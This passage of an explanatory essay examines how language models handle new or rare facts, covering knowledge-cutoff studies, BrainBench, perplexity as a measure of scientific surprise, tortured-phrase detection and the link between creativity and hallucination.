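Checking helps in either case. A program can catch a wrong answer immediately by applying the cipher again to the decoded message, and Lean can similarly check proofs. Checking a measurement requires another measurement.

### Discoveries that begin as a single paper

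Some facts are both new to humans and absent from all text until someone observes them. One example is the length of a new beetle species before a zoologist measures it. A model could use data on related beetles to narrow the range, but it could not determine this beetle's length, so it would have to guess or abstain.

A fact's rarity in training data soon stops tracking how new it is to humans. The rules of zoological naming require a published description, so a new beetle species usually enters the record as one paper. If that paper appears once in a model's training data and nothing else mentions a measurement it reports, the measurement is a singleton, and Kalai and colleagues' lower limit on errors applies. Databases and later papers may then repeat it. Newspapers and encyclopedias cover a spectacular find within days, but years may pass before anything mentions an ordinary beetle again.

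A new theorem, like a new measurement, usually first appears in a single paper. A sufficiently capable model that was not trained on the paper, or did not retain its result, could in principle prove the theorem itself, but it has no comparable way to recover a measurement.

How fast a new observation spreads depends on how much interest it attracts and is weak evidence of whether it is correct. In July 2023 a South Korean team reported that a material called LK-99 conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature. The report spread around the world within weeks, before other laboratories tried and failed to confirm it. A training set might mention the LK-99 claim thousands of times and a correct measurement of a beetle only once.

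### Events near the end of the training data

Like new measurements, recent events are rare in training data at first, because people go on writing about an event for years. A training set that ends in June contains only the first weeks of writing about something that happened in May. Recall should therefore be weaker for events shortly before the official end of the training data, and this has been observed in tests on older models.

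In *Dated Data* (2024), Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues looked for the date at which models' knowledge effectively ends. They took successive monthly versions of Wikipedia articles and measured which version each model predicted best. For several models, that version was considerably older than the newest training data. They found that this happens because new collections of web pages contain a lot of old text, and because the software that removes duplicates misses many slightly different copies of the same page. Old versions of a fact can therefore outnumber the current one even in a new collection.

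In 2024, Bowen Zhao and colleagues found a similar delay using questions whose answers change from year to year. Llama 2 had training data from 2022, yet it mostly gave answers that had been correct around 2019. Further training to answer as of 2022 considerably improved its accuracy on that year's answers. Evidently, much of the newer information was already in the model, but it had been giving older answers instead. Calderon and colleagues later measured the same problem with obscure facts rather than recent ones.

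These models are now old, and many current systems search the web for recent events. But the cause remains, because any collection of text contains less about the month before it was collected than people will eventually write. A model that answers from memory can use only what had been written by the time its training text was collected.

In 2024 Hui Dai, Ryan Teehan and Mengye Ren turned daily news into true-or-false and multiple-choice questions and tested models on events from several years. Accuracy declined over time, but it didn't fall to chance when the training data ended. Many events are partly predictable, so a model can be right about an event it has never read about. For example, a government that was stable in June will probably still be in office in July.

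Giving the models news articles from before each event raised their scores, but the downward trend remained. An article from the day after the event would reveal the outcome, while these earlier articles only improve the forecast.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Experimental results offer a more demanding test of what a model can infer about things nobody has observed. BrainBench, which Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024, pairs the summary of a real neuroscience paper with an altered version. The altered version keeps the background and methods but changes the result, for example by saying that activity in a brain region fell when it rose. The reader has to pick the real summary.

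Models picked the correct version 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for 171 human experts. A model's pick was the version to which it assigned the lower perplexity. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the papers. When the researchers removed the background and methods, accuracy dropped sharply, so the models were evidently using the description of the experiment to judge its outcome.

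A choice between two equally likely versions requires one bit of information. With a probability q of being right, the remaining uncertainty in bits is:

H(q) = −q × log₂ q − (1 − q) × log₂(1 − q)

For q = 0.81, H is about 0.70, so the model supplies roughly 0.3 of the one bit needed. An expert who is right 63% of the time supplies about 0.05. Both figures rise somewhat if the reader knows which answers are the more confident ones. The models' lead over experts is impressive, but most of the information still has to come from the laboratory. Choosing between "rose" and "fell" provides at most one bit, while a measurement to three digits can require about ten.

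Some areas of social science are easier to predict. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. They asked GPT-4 to simulate how participants would respond, and the simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorised results can't explain the success.

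GPT-4 predicted the order of the effects more accurately than their sizes, which it tended to exaggerate. It was also less accurate on a separate set of very large studies that compare many treatments at once. Survey experiments are probably a favourable case, because they measure how people react to words, and a language model was trained on a great many such reactions.

Results in AI research were harder to predict without special training. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) gave models two research ideas and asked which would score higher on a set of benchmarks. They tested 1,585 pairs from papers published after the training data ended. OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance, even when it could search earlier papers. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the outcomes of 6,000 other pairs reached 77% accuracy with the same kind of search. Its accuracy on unpublished ideas was 63.6%.

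Such predictions belong to the frontier that Uzunoglu and colleagues describe, which consists of unseen statements that existing knowledge makes more or less plausible and includes the crystal formulas in their experiments. If a model's own proposals were also 81% accurate, their mathematical formula would give about four discoveries for every falsehood. That would be far too optimistic for real research, because BrainBench supplies two candidates and guarantees that one is true, while a scientist has to think of the candidates and may well leave out the true one.

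The method behind the 81% also fails whenever the real result is the more surprising of the two versions, because the model always picks the less surprising one. The experiments that produce such results may be the ones that most needed doing.

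## Measuring how far a model's surprise matches human judgements of novelty

BrainBench treats low perplexity as a sign that a reported result is the real one. High perplexity might also be useful, as a sign that a paper contains something new. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, measured the perplexity of more than two million research papers and compared it with how other scholars received them. High-perplexity papers included more celebrated work than average, but also more retracted work.

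### Perplexity of two million abstracts

The study used five open models: GPT-2, OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B. Each model scored only papers published after its training data ended, so it could not have memorised them. For Llama and the two OLMo models, this left about 1.78 million papers in the natural and social sciences, all from April 2023 or later.

Zhang and Evans calculated the perplexity of each paper's abstract:

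perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

Here t is the number of tokens in the abstract, and p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. The formula multiplies together the values of 1/p for all the tokens and takes the t-th root. If a text has four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/250, the product is 2 × 4 × 5 × 250 = 10,000, and the perplexity is its fourth root, 10.

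One of the abstracts proposes a "distortions-sensitive" way to analyse how liquids turn into glass. Llama gave the first token of that term a probability of about 2 in a million. But a single token has little effect on the score of a whole abstract. In a 200-token abstract with a perplexity of 9, replacing a typical token with one this improbable raises the perplexity only to about 9.5.

The score is therefore a poor guide to whether a paper's main result is true. If an abstract says that a quantity rose when it fell, correcting the error may change only a word or two. BrainBench avoids this problem because its two versions of an abstract share most of their text. Zhang and Evans compare abstracts on different subjects, so topic and style probably account for much of the difference in scores.

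### Celebrated and retracted papers

To check that perplexity captures surprise, Zhang and Evans looked at papers from three lists of notable science in 2024. They also asked 11 scholars in various fields to name papers that they found surprising or unsurprising. These are the averages for Llama-3-8B:

| Group of papers | Mean perplexity |
|---|---|
| Review articles | 8.97 |
| Ordinary research articles | 9.15 |
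| Papers that the scholars called unsurprising | 9.63 |
| *Physics World*'s top ten breakthroughs | 11.02 |
| Retracted research articles | 12.09 |
| *Chemical & Engineering News*' fascinating findings | 12.19 |
| Papers linked to *Nature*'s ten people of the year | 12.25 |
| Papers that the scholars called surprising | 13.20 |

The retracted articles score higher than the physics breakthroughs and almost as high as the other two celebrated sets, so a perplexity of 12 doesn't show whether an abstract comes from a celebrated paper or a retracted one. Most likely it comes from neither. About 18% of all the papers, or some 318,000, score above the average for the *Nature* set, while the three celebrated sets contain 33 papers in total and there are 327 retracted research articles.

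Llama separates the two groups least. With retracted reviews included, it gives retracted papers an average of 11.99 and the 33 celebrated papers 11.79. OLMo-1B's averages are further apart, at 15.61 and 18.70, compared with 13.62 for all papers. But the celebrated papers' scores have a standard deviation of 6.20, twice the gap between the two groups' averages, so the scores of many individual papers must overlap.

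The scholars' nominations of 33 surprising papers and 20 unsurprising ones allow the most direct comparison between a model's surprise and human judgement. If the scores in each group roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen surprising paper has a higher Llama perplexity than a randomly chosen unsurprising one about 74% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For OLMo-1B the figure is about 83%. This is fairly good agreement, although 11 people chose all the papers and may have picked especially clear examples.

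In Zhang and Evans's results, Llama predicts the abstracts better than OLMo-1B does (its average perplexity is lower), but it is worse at separating surprising papers from unsurprising ones, possibly because a better model also predicts some of the surprising ideas. This gives little support to their expectation that perplexity will become a better measure of scientific surprise as language models improve.

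### Reviewers, journals and the humanities

Zhang and Evans also studied 8,005 conference papers with public peer reviews. Papers with higher perplexity received slightly better ratings, but the correlation was 0.03 for Llama and at most 0.07 for any model. A correlation of 0.03 accounts for less than a thousandth of the variation in ratings. Perplexity's correlation with journal impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles, was between 0.04 and 0.05. With more than a million papers, even a relationship this weak is statistically significant, but it is too weak to help judge a single paper.

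High-perplexity papers appeared more often than others in both the top 5% and the bottom 5% of journals by impact factor, which is some evidence of a split that an average can hide. A paper whose perplexity under Llama was about 2.7 times as high had 1.72 times the odds of appearing in a top journal and 1.85 times the odds of appearing in a bottom one.

Much of the excess in the bottom journals seems to come from other differences between the papers. After adjustment for field, abstract length and publication date, the factor for bottom journals fell to 1.17, while the factor for top journals was 1.84. The pattern also varied by field. In materials science, perplexity had no clear relationship with publication in a bottom journal, and in chemistry, papers with higher perplexity were less likely to appear in one.

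Reviewers seemed less certain about high-perplexity papers. Words such as "perhaps" and "might" appeared 2,012 times in reviews of the 20% of papers with the highest Llama perplexity, and 1,634 times in reviews of the lowest 20%. Reviewers also disagreed slightly more about high-perplexity papers. With OLMo-1B's scores, the average gap between a paper's highest and lowest ratings was 2.22 points in the top 20% and 2.12 in the bottom 20%. With Llama's and DeepSeek's scores, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

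In the arts and humanities, the relationship with journal rank was reversed and much stronger. Across 74,881 papers, the correlation between perplexity and impact factor was −0.23 or lower for every model. Papers with higher perplexity also tended to have fewer citations. Zhang and Evans conclude that surprise is rewarded in the sciences but not in the humanities.

Differences between fields could also explain the correlation. Abstracts in literature or history contain unusual names, quotations and foreign words, which are hard for a model to predict even when the argument is familiar. If the journals that publish such work have fewer readers, perplexity will correlate with low impact whether or not scholars dislike new ideas.

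### How much of the effect is wording

Zhang and Evans tested whether perplexity merely reflects an author's choice of words. They took 1,000 papers, replaced between one and ten words in each abstract with dictionary synonyms, and recalculated the perplexity. The average change stayed below half a standard deviation, which they take as evidence that the score reflects meaning more than phrasing.

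However, half a standard deviation is a loose limit. For Llama it is about 2.9 points, while the celebrated papers score only 2.6 points above the average for all papers and the retracted papers only 2.8 points above it. The test therefore doesn't rule out that changing ten words could move an abstract's score by as much as the effects under study.

The vocabulary of high-perplexity papers also has more than one explanation. By Llama's scores, "paradigm" was 2.9 times as frequent in the abstracts of the higher-perplexity half of papers as in the rest, and "unprecedented" was 2.2 times as frequent. These words suggest new ideas, or at least authors who say their ideas are new. But "normal", "old" and "follow" were about half as frequent or less, and the higher-perplexity half may have contained fewer clinical reports, which use these words in standard phrases about patients' ages and follow-up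 visits.

Differences between fields may also explain why papers with higher perplexity were more likely to have funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and less likely to have it from the National Institutes of Health. The two agencies fund very different subjects, and the comparison does not adjust for field. Zhang and Evans instead credit DARPA with an ability to recognise surprising research.

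Strange wording in retracted papers can come from text-processing software. *Tortured phrases* (2021) found odd substitutes for standard technical terms in *Microprocessors and Microsystems* and other journals. It hypothesises that they came from the misuse of software that translates, rewrites or generates text. *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (Martel, Lentschat and Labbé, 2024) gives the example of "flag to clamor" for "signal to noise". People use such software to hide copied text from plagiarism checkers.

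These phrases are so improbable that language models can help find them. Martel and colleagues' best method has a model predict hidden words in a paper. It found 87% of the tortured phrases, and 61% of the phrases it flagged were real cases. Maiti, Panth and Satapathy (2025), in *Semantic Reconstruction of Adversarial Plagiarism*, flag a phrase when a model trained on scientific papers gives its tokens an average probability below roughly 1 in 3,000. One of their examples is "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". They warn that legitimate jargon is hard to distinguish from disguised copying.

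A paper full of tortured phrases will have high perplexity because its wording is new, even though its content is copied and may well be true. Tortured phrases therefore probably account for part of the high perplexity of retracted papers, but how much is unknown because Zhang and Evans do not sort the retractions by cause. A paper that reports invented measurements in standard language, on the other hand, could have ordinary perplexity.

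### New phrases and creative ones

Fiction is a useful comparison because readers can judge whether a phrase is original without deciding whether it is true. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to examine short expressions in passages from *New Yorker* fiction and in passages by language models. The writers marked whether each expression made sense on its own, made sense in context and seemed novel. An expression counted as creative if it met all three conditions. The study collected 8,618 ratings.

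Saakyan and colleagues then measured how unusual each expression was by searching the public training data of two OLMo models, which cont 2.6 and 4.2 trillion tokens. They looked for the longest matching runs of words and used the counts to calculate a perplexity, which is high when an expression's word sequences are rare or absent in the training data. This measures rarity more directly than an ordinary model's perplexity does, because a neural network can give a high probability to a sentence it has never seen.

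Rarer expressions were more likely to be creative, and an increase of one standard deviation in the score roughly doubled the odds. Even so, about 91% of ratings for the rarest quarter of expressions did not meet the three conditions for creativity. Most expressions failed to meet them whether they were rare or common, because the writers considered only about 7% of the expressions novel.

The score also missed many creative expressions. About a quarter of them had below-average perplexity. One writer praised "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" as a vivid metaphor, although its word sequences are quite common. Its effect depends on the surrounding story, which a search for matching phrases does not measure. In a passage by GPT-5, a character says the morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". This was among the most unusual expressions in the study, but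 it did not make sense in context.

In the human stories, rare expressions made sense in context about as often as common ones, but in the OLMo passages, rarer expressions were less likely to make sense. GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 showed a similar tendency, but the sample was too small to establish it. An unusual phrase may therefore be a stronger warning sign in a model's writing than in a person's. However, this result concerns sense and style in fiction and may not carry over to factual claims.

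### Whether invention and error rise together

If rare output tends to be either inventive or wrong, more inventive models might also make more errors. Tang, Li and colleagues (*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, 2026) tested this by scoring each response for both inventiveness and error. They gave 79 models the same 80 prompts and obtained 6,229 usable responses. The prompts asked for stories based on a list of facts, scientific hypotheses based on fixed evidence, solutions that used only certain tools, and several other kinds of invention.

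In this test, "hallucination" means content that the prompt does not support, whether or not it is true of the world. If a prompt allows only a rope and a bucket, a clever new use for the bucket counts as imagination, but adding a ladder counts as hallucination.

Across the models, imagination and hallucination had a correlation of −0.41, so the more imaginative models tended to add less unsupported content. Tang and colleagues also examined 189 combinations of a type of imagination, a type of hallucination and a scoring method. Of the 23 correlations that passed all their statistical checks, 22 were negative. They conclude that imagination counteracts hallucination.

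That conclusion is too strong. Adjusting for general capability shrank the correlation to −0.09, which suggests that more capable models may simply do better on both scores. The adjustment may remove too much, though, because for some models the measure of capability comes from the imagination scores themselves. When two people rated the responses, the correlation was only −0.14. The scoring also creates some of the correlation, because two of the three methods lower a response's imagination score for breaking the prompt's limits or adding unsupported content. The third method, which makes no such deduction, produced six of the 22 negative results.

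The test is evidence against the idea that inventive models must be unreliable. It doesn't contradict the tradeoff between discoveries and falsehoods that Uzunoglu and colleagues derived, because that concerns how much of one model's unseen output is true. Comparing 79 different models cannot show what happens when someone makes a single model more inventive or more cautious.

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, took the second approach. They applied three methods of reducing hallucination to models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and measured the effect on programs and stories:

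| Method | How it works | Effect on variety |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft | Usually a rise of 2% to 8%, and up to 12.5% for the smallest model |
| Decoding by Contrasting Layers | The system subtracts the predictions of an early layer of the network from those of the last layer | Usually a fall of 0.5% to 3%, and up to 8% for the smallest model |
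| Retrieval | The system adds relevant documents to the prompt | Between −5% and +3%, with no clear direction |

Only one of the three methods consistently reduced variety, though all three should have if invention and error had a single common cause. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that questioning a draft leads the model to consider other solutions. They also found that a model's early layers were the best predictors of variety, which might explain why subtracting those layers' predictions reduces variety.

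The study measured variety more than discovery. It scored programs by the share of their techniques that did not appear in a set of human solutions, and a program could score well even if it did not work. Stories scored higher if their word sequences were more varied. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that both tasks are only stand-ins for scientific hypotheses. They relied on earlier evidence that the methods reduce hallucination and did not measure errors in the same responses.

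*CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) identified parameters that mattered more for prompts such as "Surprise me" than for prompts such as "Be precise", and increased their values in six models. In a study with 720 human raters, the raters judged the altered models' ideas for using everyday objects to be more original and surprising on average, but less useful. One idea was to hollow out a book and turn it into a giant marimba.

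Schapiro and colleagues also report evidence that the parameters for this kind of thinking cannot be separated from those for factual reasoning, which would make it difficult to increase one without affecting the other. Together with the Chain of Verification results, this suggests that the effect on accuracy depends on the method used to make a model more inventive. A step that checks each idea may increase variety, while a change that favours unusual ideas may produce more bad ones.

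### A rarity alarm for surprising claims

A developer might still hope to use rarity as a warning that a claim is false. In an invented example, an AI system produces 1,000 surprising claims, of which 50 are true and 950 are false. An alarm for claims that are improbable given the training data flags 855 of the false claims (90%) and 40 of the true ones (80%).

The alarm flagged 895 claims, including nine out of ten of the false ones. Of the flagged claims, 40 (about 4.5%) are true, compared with 5% of all claims. Knowing that a claim was flagged therefore barely helps a reader decide whether to believe it.

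An alarm is more informative the more its rates of flagging true and false claims differ. Here a true claim is 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, times as likely as a false one to set it off. The alarm therefore multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.89, from 1:19 to about 1:21. If the two rates were equal, the odds would not change, however many false claims it caught.

The same alarm could work well on ordinary facts. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers about well-known subjects are true, and the alarm flags 90 of the 100 false answers but only 45 of the true ones. Two thirds of the flagged answers are false, compared with a tenth of all answers. Rarity helps here because the true answers are common in the training data. A discovery is missing from it, as most falsehoods are, so rarity does little to separate the two.

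The result depends on the assumed figures of 80% and 90%. If the alarm flagged only 20% of the true surprising claims, just 1.2% of the flagged claims would be true, and the alarm would be a useful warning. Celebrated and retracted papers have similar perplexity, which suggests that the two rates are close, but this evidence is rough because retracted papers are not always false and celebrated ones are not always true. The assumption that 5% of the claims are true is at least realistic, since 6.5% of the answers to Erdős problems that Feng and colleagues could grade solved the intended question.

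Checking perplexity with a second model would not help much. Zhang and Evans found that their four newer models ranked papers by perplexity in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.93. If one model assigns a claim low probability, another probably will too, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

Better evidence has to come from a test whose result depends on whether the claim is true, such as a proof check or a repeated measurement. Suppose, again with invented figures, that someone tries to reproduce each of the 1,000 claims, and 90% of the true claims pass but only 2% of the false ones do.

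| Result | True claims | False claims | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| The alarm flags the claim | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| The alarm does not flag the claim | 10 | 95 | 9.5% |
| The claim passes the attempt to reproduce it | 45 | 19 | 70% |

The attempt to reproduce the claims misses five of the 50 true ones, but a claim that passes is 14 times as likely to be true as an untested one. Even among claims that the alarm does not flag, nine in ten are false.

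Testing claims can also provide a better measure of surprise. *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) explains that measures based on word frequency treat "unlikely" as meaning "unexpected" and ignore what people believed beforehand. Bayesian surprise instead measures how far new evidence changes a belief. By this measure, a plainly worded sentence can be very surprising if it reports a result that contradicts what everyone thought.

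*AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a system built on this idea. A GPT-4o agent proposes a hypothesis about a dataset and writes a program to test it. The system then compares the model's belief in the hypothesis before and after the test, and uses large changes to guide its search. People with science degrees found 67% of the resulting hypotheses surprising. The figure was 11% when the system instead prompted the model to judge directly whether a hypothesis was surprising and used those judgements to guide the search.

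This is much closer agreement with human judgement, and each hypothesis has at least been tested on some data. In a sample of 175 tests, the human checkers judged about 98% valid and about 98% correctly programmed. But the system tries up to 500 hypotheses on one set of data, so some false ones will fit by chance. Finding out which of them are true would require new data.
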